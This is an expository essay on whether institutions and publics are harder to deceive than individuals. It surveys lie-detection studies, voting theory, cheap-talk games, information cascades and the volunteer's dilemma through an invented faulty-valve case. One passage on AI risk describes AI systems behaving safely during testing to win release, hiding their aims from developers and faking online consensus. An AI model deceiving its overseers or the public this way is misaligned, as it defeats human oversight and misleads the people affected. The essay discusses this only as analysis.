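# Whether a Large Group of People Is Harder to Deceive Than One Person

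## What it means to deceive one person, an institution or a public

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, either on purpose or because the false belief serves the deceiver's goal. The deceiver may lie outright, forge a document, or select true statements to lead the listener to a wrong conclusion. Psychologists have mostly studied one person lying to another. But companies, ministries and whole populations also act on false claims that serve someone's interests, and opinions differ on whether they are harder to fool than a single person. A large group contains more people who might notice that something is wrong, and some of them often have something to gain by looking. However, its members also copy one another, assume that someone else has checked, and may all depend on one source.

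In an invented case, an engineer at a valve maker pressure-tests 200 gas-boiler valves, and nine of them leak. She writes in her safety report that all 200 held. She shows the report to her manager, who must decide whether to ship the valves. The manager sends it to a boiler company, where a purchasing office, a test laboratory and a legal department each have some part in approving the valve. Two years later, after newspaper stories about gas leaks, the boiler company publishes the report to reassure the public.

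### Deception, error and persuasion

Only the engineer deceives anyone here. The manager and the company pass on a false claim, but they believe it, so they are mistaken, as is the country that believes them. If the engineer had misread a gauge, she would be mistaken too, and no one would have deceived anyone. She could also deceive without writing anything false. A report stating that 191 valves held pressure for an hour would be true, and a manager who read it would very likely conclude that none had leaked. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) gives a similar example of a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will.

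On the traditional definition of deception, as Tarsney describes it, the deceiver must intend to produce a particular belief and must think that belief false. This fits the engineer well, but it fits less well when a misleading document results from ten people's edits and none of them planned the result. It fits AI systems badly, since philosophers dispute whether they have beliefs or intentions at all. The survey *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) therefore defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition above includes the words "or because the false belief serves the deceiver's goal" for the same reason.

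Without intent, though, something else has to separate deception from error. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also titled *AI Deception*, propose looking at the pattern of false signals. A false signal counts as deceptive if it becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. One misplaced zero in a safety report is a slip, but misplaced zeros in report after report would meet the test if they always favoured shipping and appeared most often when a large order was waiting, whatever the engineer intended.

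Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by any message, true or false. If the engineer hands over the complete data and argues that a leak rate of 4.5% is tolerable in this kind of boiler, she may persuade her manager without deceiving him. So an experiment in which a message shifts people's opinions shows persuasion, but it bears on deception only if the message left them believing something false. Much deception also shifts nobody's opinion, because its purpose is to maintain a belief that people already hold, such as the belief that their boiler is safe.

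### Who has to believe it

The manager is one person, so the deception succeeds if he believes the report. If he doubts it, he has only his own time and contacts to check it.

The boiler company is an institution because it divides a decision among roles, keeps records and assigns some people to check. Its laboratory can buy a box of valves and pressure-test them itself. This is verification, which means checking a claim against evidence that the person making it does not control. Rereading the engineer's report, however carefully, is not verification. It is more useful to ask what a company acts on than what it believes, and one person's approval often determines what it acts on. If the head of purchasing approves the valve, the company buys it, whatever the laboratory staff privately think. She is the decisive person, whose belief settles what the institution does. An institution can therefore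 act on a false claim that most of its staff doubt or have never heard of.

No one is assigned to check claims on behalf of a public. Journalists, academics and rival manufacturers may look into the valve, and each is an observer, meaning anyone who could notice that the claim is false, but none of them owes it to the others to look. Countries do appoint regulators, but when a regulator examines the valve, the liar faces another institution with its own decisive people. Householders learn the result second-hand, as they learn everything about the valve, through channels such as a newspaper, a television bulletin, a plumber or an AI assistant. If three of these channels repeat the company's press release, a householder who compares them is still consulting only one source. Sources are independent only when their errors have no common cause. Corroboration, the support a claim gains when a further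 source agrees, is real only to the extent that the further source is independent of the earlier ones.

### How well one person does

The standard figure for individuals comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents in which 4,435 people tried to convince 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, a stranger makes a statement and the judge must say on the spot whether it is a lie, with no equipment, training or chance to look anything up. About half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Bond and DePaulo suspect that this tendency is stronger in ordinary life, where nobody asks the listener to decide whether each remark is true.

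In 19 studies that gave the same statements to professionals (police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors) and laypeople, the professionals were no better at detecting lies. It also seems that a large group can't rely on a few gifted members to catch lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than the best scores that guessing would produce among so many people. Preparation helps the liar slightly, and a written report can be prepared about as thoroughly as any statement.

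Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that average accuracy at detecting lies is just above chance because a small share of people are very bad liars who give themselves away. For everyone else, he argues, looking honest has little to do with being honest. If he is right, someone judging a competent liar is less accurate than the 54% average.

Overall accuracy also depends on the share of statements that are lies. A model by Hee Sun Park and Levine computes it as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If one safety report in a hundred is false, a manager who performs at Bond and DePaulo's rates judges 0.99 × 61% + 0.01 × 47%, or about 61%, of reports correctly. That is higher than the 54% he would score if half the reports were false, but he still believes more than half of the false ones.

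### How people find out

Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that their judges had to decide at once. Outside the laboratory, people have time. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to describe how they had caught a lie. The students seldom mentioned the liar's manner. They had heard something from a third party, come across physical evidence, noticed a clash with what they already knew, or received a confession, often days, weeks or months after the lie. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (Novotny, Carr and Frank, 2018) reports that 2.4% of those in the original study relied on behaviour alone. When Novotny, Carr and Frank repeated the study, 75 students described how they had discovered a lie. Of these, 37% named physical evidence, 36% named a third party, and one student named the liar's behaviour.

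Novotny and colleagues think behaviour still matters at an earlier stage. When they asked a different group how they had come to *suspect* a lie, 43% cited the way the person spoke or acted. In the University at Buffalo's *Are they lying?* (2018), Frank says that such signs can start a search, but that only "unimpeachable, corroborating evidence" can finish it. But Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, reanalysed the same data and found that suspicion, too, tended to start from outside information.

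The broader finding has held up fairly well, with exceptions. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, report that 82% of the clues people mentioned across four studies came from outside the liar's behaviour. But behaviour was still the more common answer when Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, asked 70 students similar questions. The delay is less certain than the source of the clues. In the 2021 study, 25 students logged the 67 lies they caught over ten weeks, and they caught 43% of them within ten minutes. In 61% of cases, they had suspected nothing before they came across the evidence.

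Experiments that give judges outside information provide more direct support. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight in which judges who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on scored 57%, while those who also knew the context scored 75%. In another experiment, judges who only saw the speaker scored 51%, and those who also knew what the speaker stood to gain scored 76%. A third group knew the incentives but never saw the speaker, and it scored 97%, apparently because watching the speaker had distracted the second group from the incentives, which were the better clue.

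None of this reveals how many lies go uncaught, since nobody can report a lie they never discovered, and the students were mostly catching friends and relatives, who confess more readily than valve makers do. Still, for anyone interested in groups, how people find out matters more than the 54%. Put nine directors of the boiler company in a room with the engineer, and let each judge her honesty at Bond and DePaulo's rates, independently of the others. If she is lying, the chance that at least one of them doubts her is 99.7%. That sounds like a strong defence until one does the same sum for an honest engineer, whom at least one director will doubt 98.8% of the time. A raised hand means almost nothing. Counting the hands is somewhat better, but on average the liar draws only 4.2 doubters and the honest engineer 3.5. (Whether real groups beat individuals at this task is a matter for experiment.)

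Extra people can contribute evidence, which is more useful than extra impressions. Each may know a third party, hold an old test record, or own a boiler that leaks. An institution also keeps the report on file, so someone can compare it with the repair statistics two years later. If most lies come to light through outside evidence, a group's advantage, where it has one, comes from having more separate places where such evidence can surface and more time to wait for it. That advantage disappears if the engineer ran the only test and everyone else works from her report, because nine directors or nine million householders then have no more to compare than the manager had.

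### What "harder" and "success" can mean

A company can be harder to deceive than a manager in several ways. The lie may be less likely to succeed. It may take more effort, because an engineer has to forge laboratory records as well as a report, or recruit accomplices (people who know of the deception and must stay silent or help for it to succeed). Or the lie may succeed at first but be discovered sooner.

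These measures can conflict. If the boiler company believes the report for only three weeks, the engineer has still succeeded if the valves are in people's kitchens by then, but has failed if they are still in the warehouse. A low chance of success can also matter little when attempts take little effort. A valve maker who approaches ten companies, with a one-in-ten chance of fooling each, has about a 65% chance of fooling at least one, provided that the companies decide independently and don't hear of each other's refusals.

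The definition of success makes an even larger difference. Suppose each of the nine directors has a 53% chance of believing the false report, the rate at which Bond and DePaulo's judges took lies for truths. If their errors are independent, the chance that all nine believe it is 0.53⁹, or about 0.3%, while the chance that a majority does is 57%. If only the chair's belief counts, the chance is 53%, the same as for the manager alone. If the engineer needs just one director to believe the report and champion the valve, her chance is 1 − 0.47⁹, or 99.9%. The same lie told to the same board can therefore be almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed, depending on how many directors she has to convince.

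All four figures depend on the directors erring independently. If they all relied on the same briefing and were right or wrong together, every figure would be 53%, and the board would be exactly as hard to deceive as one person. This is an extreme case of correlated error, the tendency of several observers or sources to be wrong about the same thing at the same time.

A lie can also succeed in a weaker sense, when the engineer convinces hardly anyone but nobody acts on their doubt. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) note that publicly accusing someone of lying can damage the accuser's reputation, especially if the accusation proves mistaken, and that detecting a lie often takes time and information from third parties. A laboratory technician who finds the report too good to be true may reasonably say nothing, and in an institution her silence can be enough for the valve to be approved. A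 public seldom makes one decision, so this kind of success is harder to define there, but a lie that leaves most people vaguely suspicious and nobody organised may serve a company as well as one they believe.

In AI risk, the deceiver is an AI system or a person using one, and the target may be one person, an institution or a public. Peter Park and colleagues worry about systems that behave safely during testing so that the developer releases them, and about fraud and election tampering. Chen and colleagues describe harms that spread from single users to organisations and then to society. An AI system that hides its aims from its developer faces a small institution that can test it repeatedly, but it may need to fool only the few people who approve a release. Misleading a government means getting past ministries and agencies with their own records and advisers. To mislead a population, a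 system would have to reach people through many channels, though Tarsney notes that it might also imitate enormous numbers of people online. That would produce a synthetic consensus, in which one actor makes it falsely appear that many separate people or systems agree.

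## The view that many people are harder to deceive than one

Someone who holds this view can accept that individuals are bad at detecting lies, but claims that numbers make up for it. A liar who could fool any one member of a group may still fail to fool the group, because one member happens to find the evidence or because the lie has to look right from too many angles at once. Four arguments support the claim, drawn from elementary probability, wartime intelligence, voting theory and game theory. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier adds that individuals are less gullible than most people suppose.

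### One detector may be enough

Suppose each person at the boiler company who handles the new valve has a 5% chance of noticing that the safety report is false and saying so. One person then fails to expose the lie 95% of the time. If they act independently, two people both fail 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the time. In general, if each of n independent observers has a probability p of spotting and reporting a lie, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% for ten observers and about 92% for fifty.

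The public is larger, so exposure is likely even with a much smaller p. If 5,000 households own the boiler and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of tracing a leak to the valve and telling a journalist, the chance of exposure is about 99%.

Under the formula, a larger group also gives people less reason to lie. If a single observer has a 5% chance of exposing a lie, the liar gains on average unless the loss from exposure would be more than 19 times the gain from success. With fifty such observers, the liar gains on average only if the gain from success would be more than about 12 times the loss from exposure. Part of a group's protection may therefore come from deterring lies, and studies of discovered lies would miss this effect.

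This differs from the mistake about the nine directors, at least one of whom was almost certain to doubt the engineer whether or not she was lying. The directors were judging her manner, and people who do that often doubt an honest engineer. A technician who has watched a valve leak is much less likely to accuse an honest engineer. Suppose each of fifty observers has a 5% chance of exposing a real lie and a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting an honest claim. The group then catches about 92% of lies and wrongly reports about 5% of honest claims, so even a single report from it deserves attention.

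The 5% also hides several steps. A technician has to notice the leak, decide to mention it and find someone who will listen. If 20% of observers would notice and a quarter of those would speak up, p is 5%. If only a tenth would speak up, p is 2%, and the chance that fifty observers expose the lie falls from 92% to 64%. An institution can raise the figure by giving its staff a duty to report and somewhere to do it, whereas a householder with a faulty valve has to get the attention of strangers. (Accomplices who talk are another way for a lie to come out, and observers who share their evidence count for fewer than their number.)

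### More channels to forge

A false story also has to agree with whatever else the target can observe. An army learns about its enemy from radar, intercepted radio messages, aerial photographs and spies, so a deceiver who forges the radio traffic but does not also fake the photographs may be found out. *Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA research paper that collected rules of thumb for military deception, calls this Jones's Lemma, after R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder when the target has more channels of information, but, up to a point, the target is more likely to believe the story when the deceiver controls more of those channels.

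Jones remarked that telephone hoaxes are easy because the hoaxer only has to fake a voice. A hoaxer posing as a gas inspector needs only the right tone on the telephone, but at the door he would also need a uniform and probably a van. Jones's other example was the metal strips that bombers dropped to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. He noted that they worked best when the defenders relied on radar alone, and on a single frequency. Strips cut for one frequency reflect others less well, and they make no engine noise.

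The arithmetic resembles the one-detector formula. If a deceiver can convincingly forge any one channel 90% of the time, and success with one channel doesn't affect success with the others, they will convincingly forge all five channels only 59% of the time.

The other half of the lemma follows from the way people treat corroboration. Suppose an intelligence officer gives a 20% chance to an attack in the north. She assumes each channel is four times likelier to report northern preparations if the attack is coming there than if it isn't. One such report raises her estimate to 50%, a second to 80% and a third to 94%. If the enemy planted all three, she is now nearly certain of something false, although she reasoned correctly from the assumption that her channels were independent. An honest fourth report of equal weight, pointing south, would lower her estimate only to 80%, which is still further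 from the truth than the 50% she would have reached with a single planted report. Extra channels protect her only if the enemy does not control them.

The lemma has less evidence behind it than its name suggests. *Deception Maxims* contains data on 232 battles, but it supports the lemma with Jones's remarks and doesn't use the data to check whether targets with more channels were harder to fool. The lemma is best read as the observation of someone with unusual experience of deception.

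It also applies better to some institutions than to the public. An intelligence service has different kinds of sensors and pays analysts to compare what they detect. An ordinary person may have as many channels of information, but she seldom compares them, and nearly all of them carry words, which are easier to forge than a matching radar echo and photograph.

### Pooling many judgments

The third argument is that a group can reach the right answer by combining weak opinions, even if no member finds decisive evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its probability of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

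If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 92%. With 101 members, the majority is wrong less than once in ten thousand decisions. On average about 30 of the 101 err, and at least 51 must err for the majority to be wrong, which almost never happens unless something makes them err together. A liar can therefore fool many members of such a group and still lose the vote.

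The argument requires each member to be right more than half the time, but Bond and DePaulo's judges recognised only 47% of lies. At that rate, a majority of 101 independent judges would recognise a lie about 27% of the time, less often than one judge alone. A defender of groups could reasonably reply that the same judges doubted 47% of liars but only 39% of honest speakers, so a group could treat a speaker as lying whenever more than 43% of its members had doubts. With a thousand independent judges, that rule would be wrong only about once in 200 times, for liars and honest speakers alike. But those percentages are averages over many speakers. If Levine is right that some liars simply look honest, most of a thousand people watching one of them will make the same mistake, and a different voting rule won't help.

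Independence causes even more difficulty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call it "notoriously violated". Even a secret ballot, which prevents voters from copying one another, doesn't secure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never meet may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. If one voter who heard the witness is wrong, the witness was probably misleading, so the others who heard the witness are probably wrong too.

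Theorists can partly repair the theorem by requiring only that votes be independent given the circumstances the jurors share. Once we account for what the witness said, learning that one juror erred may not help us predict whether another did. The repaired theorem then needs jurors to be right more than half the time in every set of circumstances, including the bad ones, which is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a trial with lying witnesses who seem honest as one example of a task that people probably get wrong more often than right.

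Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prove a more modest result, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in four cases out of five and misleading in the fifth. Each person is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which makes 62% overall. A group of 101 is right in almost exactly 80% of all cases, because it nearly always gets the sound cases right and the misleading ones wrong. In the misleading cases, though, the group has practically no chance of seeing the truth, while one person working alone has a 30% chance. If a liar arranged those cases, he would deceive the group more easily than one person, even though the group is right more often overall.

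### One story for every audience

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that wants the agency rating its bonds to think profits are high and the union it bargains with to think they are low. If the firm talks to either one alone, it has a reason to lie, and the listener has no reason to believe it. If it has to make one statement to both, a lie that helps with one hurts with the other, so the firm may do best by telling the truth. "Cheap talk" means claims that are free to make and impossible to verify, so any honesty in the model comes from the speaker's incentives alone.

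In the model, a speaker knows which of two states is true. Each of two listeners chooses an action, and each does best if her action fits the true state. Let v₁ be the speaker's gain in state 1 if the first listener acts on the truth rather than the falsehood, and let v₂ be the same gain in state 2. A negative value means the speaker would rather she got it wrong. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains from the second listener. When the speaker talks to the first listener in private, she can believe him only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, since otherwise he would lie in one of the states and she knows this. The same holds for the second listener with w₁ and w₂. In public he must say the same thing to both, so only his total gain in each state matters, and he is credible if neither v₁ + w₁ nor v₂ + w₂ is negative.

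If the speaker would be honest with each listener in private, he will be honest with both in public. In what Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline, he would lie to one listener in private, but he gains so much from the other's knowing the truth that he tells it to both in public. In mutual discipline, he would lie to either alone, as the firm would, but in public the two temptations cancel and he tells the truth. With subversion, however, he would be honest with one listener in private, and the presence of the other makes his word worthless to both. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summit meetings would turn into "vacuous posturing" if every statement were public, and that people write less honest letters of recommendation when the candidate will read them.

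Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the first laboratory test, with 48 Princeton students who played for money and changed roles between rounds. One student learned whether the state was heads or tails and sent a true or false message to one or two listeners. In the mutual-discipline game, the speaker always wanted the first listener to act as if the state were tails and the second as if it were heads. If both listeners believed him, he earned a total of 30 points for telling the truth and 20 for lying. The table gives the share of messages that were true. The theory predicts 100% where honest communication is possible and 50%, the same as chance, where it isn't.

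| Case | First listener alone | Second listener alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% |

The mutual-discipline row is probably the best experimental support for the view that an audience restrains a liar. Listeners alone with the speaker in those games acted on his message more than 80% of the time, although it was true only 43% or 63% of the time. Many earned fewer points because they trusted him too much. In public they trusted him slightly more, and he nearly always told the truth. The subversion and one-sided rows differ only in how much the speaker earned when the friendly listener chose correctly. In both games he earned 15 points if the hostile listener chose wrongly. He mostly told the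 truth when the friendly listener's correct choice earned him 25 points, and did so less often when it earned him only 10.

The speakers changed their behaviour as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons between private and public talk, and the listeners did so in eight. In the one-sided game, the listener whose interests clashed with the speaker's acted on his message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov think these listeners looked at their own conflict with the speaker and ignored the other listener, whose presence gave the speaker a reason to tell the truth. Such mistakes became rarer with practice.

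In a second experiment, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that speaking publicly makes speakers more honest, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory". Making the theory more realistic also weakens its support for the view that large audiences are harder to deceive. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the speaker three possible types instead of two and found cases in which the speaker can talk credibly in private but not in public.

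A speaker can also avoid the discipline by talking to each audience separately. A politician can promise one thing to conservatives and another to liberals, and if neither group hears the other promise, he is in effect dealing with two single listeners. Or the speaker can say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay with the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. A truthful announcement would make one of them leave, so the boss keeps both by saying nothing.

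### Mercier's case that people are vigilant

The arguments so far assume that individuals are easy to deceive, which Mercier disputes. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He reasons that if listening to others had done our ancestors more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. Talking to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he calls the resulting habits "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two clash. A good argument can overcome this resistance, and so can trust, which depends on whether the speaker seems to know the subject and whether he has a reason to mislead. When people hear someone else's estimate of the length of the Nile, they move their own estimate only about a third of the way towards it.

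This gives Mercier a reason to think that a public is harder to persuade than its members one at a time. A friend can answer objections and would damage the friendship by lying. An advertiser or a propaganda ministry addresses millions of people who can't argue back, don't know how competent it is and suspect that it wants something from them. He therefore thinks most of them accept the parts of the message that agree with what they already believed and ignore the rest. His page for the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, says that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. Harkness (2020), in a review of his ideas, mentions one of the hardest cases for him, Nazi Germany, where Mercier maintains that the propaganda did not deceive most people.

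Even if all of that is true, it concerns persuasion more than deception. People don't resist a lie that only maintains what they already think, and their stubbornness makes a false belief hard to correct. Mercier himself points out that people who refuse vaccines have heard accurate information somewhere and rejected it. And the Nazi regime could govern without convincing most Germans of what it said.

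How vigilant people are also depends on how much a mistake would harm them. Mercier separates intuitive beliefs, which people act on, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold confidently without acting on them. Someone who says under his own name that an all-powerful agency murders its critics is not behaving as though he believed it. Mercier accepts that people take less care over beliefs that don't matter to them personally. But a single voter's opinion about nuclear power has almost no effect on her own life, and Mercier agrees that mistaken fears of it, shared by millions, have had dramatic effects on policy. If so, people are most alert when shopping and least alert when forming opinions on public affairs, where some of the most consequential lies are told.

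Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people exaggerate human gullibility, but argues that Mercier underestimates how effective self-interested manipulation and deception can be. The reviewer especially disputes the idea that changing someone's mind takes long-established trust, proven expertise and sound arguments. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, objected that day traders mostly lose money, and that only the first few per cent of members can hope to profit from multilevel marketing schemes, where members earn by recruiting other members. Mercier replied that day trading is a form of gambling, which people take up without anyone persuading them. He was less sure about the marketing schemes, but suggested that many members might enjoy the selling and lose little.

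I think the schemes are the stronger example because they don't rely on mass persuasion. Each recruit hears about the scheme from a friend, who is often sincere, and trusts her for exactly the reasons Mercier considers sound. A false claim can reach millions of people this way through private conversations, and in each one the listener has only one person to judge.

### What the arguments assume

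All of these arguments depend on the members of a group differing in some way that the liar can't remove. In the first three, the members have different evidence, and that difference disappears if everyone works from the engineer's report. When Wiblin asked for a consistent weakness in human judgement, Mercier replied that people sometimes hear the same thing from many others and fail to notice that it all came from one source. Farrell and Gibbons's listeners have no evidence of their own, so they have to differ in what they want, and that difference helps only if they hear the same words.

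Someone also has to combine what the group's members know or suspect. A technician's discovery is useless until it reaches a person who can stop the order, an intelligence service has to compare its radar with its photographs, and a board has to find out how many of its members have doubts. Institutions can assign these jobs, though they may do them badly.

Finally, the arguments assume that the liar must deceive many people or keep the lie going long enough for many people to examine it, but some lies can succeed without either. For example, once the head of purchasing has signed the order, the company's fifty observers can expose the engineer only after the sale.

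## The view that many people can be as easy to deceive as one, or easier

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ suggests that a large group is very hard to deceive. People who hold the opposite view accept the formula, but deny that p stays the same as the group grows or that n people always provide n separate chances of discovery. Members of a group may copy one another, or leave the checking to one another. A deceiver may also send them different messages, or pass on only the true findings that suit him. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have modelled all four possibilities. Most of their models assume that people reason sensibly from what they see, so Mercier's evidence that individuals are vigilant doesn't refute them.

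### Copying

Suppose the valve maker offers its faulty valve to one boiler company after another. Each company runs a quick test, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each company can see whether earlier companies bought the valve, but not what their tests found. Before testing, every company thinks the valve is as likely to be sound as faulty. A company that relied only on its own test would buy the faulty valve 30% of the time.

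The first company can only follow its own test. If it buys, the second company knows that the first test was favourable. If the second company's test is favourable too, it buys. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. A third company that sees two purchases knows that the first test was favourable and that the second probably was, which makes the valve about 75% likely to be sound. An unfavourable test of its own lowers that only to 57%, so it buys anyway. Later companies therefore learn nothing about its test from its purchase, so the fourth and fifth companies are in the same position. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Two refusals at the start produce a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two companies disagree, their tests cancel out and the third company is in the same position as the first.

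Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published this model in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research. When the valve is faulty, the first two companies both buy it 19.5% of the time and both refuse it 59.5% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process begins again. The market therefore ends up in the wrong cascade 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%, of the time. A thousand companies do hardly better than one company alone, which errs 30% of the time. If they could see one another's test results instead of only the purchases, their chance of error would shrink towards zero.

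Copying among companies greatly helps a liar who needs to sell to most of the market. If a thousand companies each followed their own test, about 300 would buy the faulty valve, and Condorcet's theorem implies that the chance of most of the thousand buying it would be practically zero. If the companies copied one another, the liar would have a 25% chance of selling to nearly all of them.

He can also improve his odds by arranging the first purchases. If a secret subsidiary of the valve maker buys first and nobody suspects it, the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 25% to about 74%. If subsidiaries make the first two purchases, every later company buys. Companies that watch one another are then far easier to fool than a company that relies only on its own test.

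The outcome changes if buyers know what share of purchases are fake, but not which ones, as *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) assumes. In that paper, an undecided buyer also follows her own test instead of tossing a coin. This by itself lowers the chance of a wrong cascade to about 16%, because her choice then reveals what she found. By the paper's formulas, a very small share of fakes lowers the chance further, to about 14%. A purchase might be fake, but a refusal is certainly genuine, so after one of each the evidence is slightly against the valve, and one more refusal is enough to start a run of refusals. Larger shares of fakes can help the faker, but not steadily. The chance of a wrong cascade reaches about 37% when just under 31% of buyers are fake, then drops to 21% just above that share, because buyers then want to see three purchases in a row before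 they copy.

Cascades are also fragile. However many companies have joined one, it rests on little more evidence than a single test, so one new published test of the same quality can be enough to make companies consult their own results again. A later company with a much better laboratory can also break the cascade. The order in which people speak matters too. If the first company is known to have a slightly better test than the rest, such as one that is right 71% of the time, everyone follows it, so the whole market is wrong 29% of the time and the liar has to fool only one company. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts still do something similar.

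More detailed choices can also help. If companies could order any quantity, and ordered more when they were more confident, each order would reveal the buyer's test result and no cascade would form. But adding just one intermediate option can do harm. Suppose a company can order none, half or all of the valves it needs, and its losses grow with the square of its error. A company that is 70% sure of the valve and one that is 30% sure would both order half, so nobody would learn anything from the orders.

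There is evidence that people copy mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which finance professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choice even when their own information pointed to a different one. They also cite a study of patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A liar could exploit the same habit, though none of this research involved one. An institution can guard against it by having its staff write down their findings before they hear anyone else's. Members of the public mostly see what other people buy, share or vote for, but seldom learn their reasons.

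### Leaving the check to others

In the one-detector formula, an observer's chance of exposing a lie doesn't depend on how many colleagues she has. But checking takes time and money, and someone with many colleagues can hope that one of them will do it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each person would prefer someone else to volunteer.

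Suppose that a thorough test of the valve costs £200, that any company that runs one publishes the result, and that the result is worth £1,000 to every company considering the valve. A company on its own will test, since it gains £800. If several identical companies cannot coordinate, each may test with some probability. A company will choose at random only if testing and waiting are equally good. Testing yields £800 for certain, while waiting yields £1,000 if another company tests and nothing otherwise, so the two are equal on average when there is a 20% chance that none of the others tests.

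In general, if the check costs c and is worth b to each of n people, then (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. Each person therefore checks with probability p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below use c/b = 1/5.

| Companies | Chance that each one tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
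| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A hundred companies are therefore more likely to let the valve through than one. The figure levels off at 20% because each company faces a 20% chance that the others will do nothing, and in a large group its own small chance of testing hardly changes that. If the test cost £800, the figure would approach 80%. If the test cost more than any one company stood to gain, none would test. Householders who could send a valve to a laboratory may usually be in this position.

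*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. Groups ranged from two to twelve people, and volunteering cost a quarter of what each person gained if anyone volunteered. *Application*, an online textbook chapter, refits the data with a model in which people sometimes choose wrongly, and gives volunteering rates of 67% in pairs and 20% in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody would volunteer in about 11% of pairs and 7% of groups of twelve, compared with 6% and 22% in Diekmann's equilibrium.

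Larger groups did better still. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had a volunteer, whereas in equilibrium about ten of them would have had none. Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer when volunteering cost half the benefit, and 41% when it cost four fifths. Only two groups had 39 members and two had about 100, so the evidence for the largest sizes is thin. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) offered a bonus to the whole team if at least one member did an extra round of rating comments for hate speech. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter when the workers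 learned that the extra round served no purpose beyond the money.

Theory and experiment probably disagree because people differ. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) let one, two or four bystanders pay to stop another player from losing money. In larger groups, each bystander helped later and less often, but the victim still got help sooner and more often. About 30% of participants never helped. At that rate, a lone bystander has a 30% chance of being someone who never helps, but a group of four has less than a 1% chance of containing only such people.

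These experiments suggest that when people leave the check to others, each person does less, but the group is usually still protected. But the participants knew that there was a job to do and what it was worth, and one volunteer was always enough. Someone who reads a well-forged safety report does not know there is anything to find, and one check may miss the forgery. People also tend to conclude from others' calm that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Campos-Mercade deliberately ruled this out by telling every bystander exactly how much the victim was losing. A liar benefits most when it is present, because each person then takes the previous person's failure to check as a sign that checking is unnecessary, much as in a cascade.

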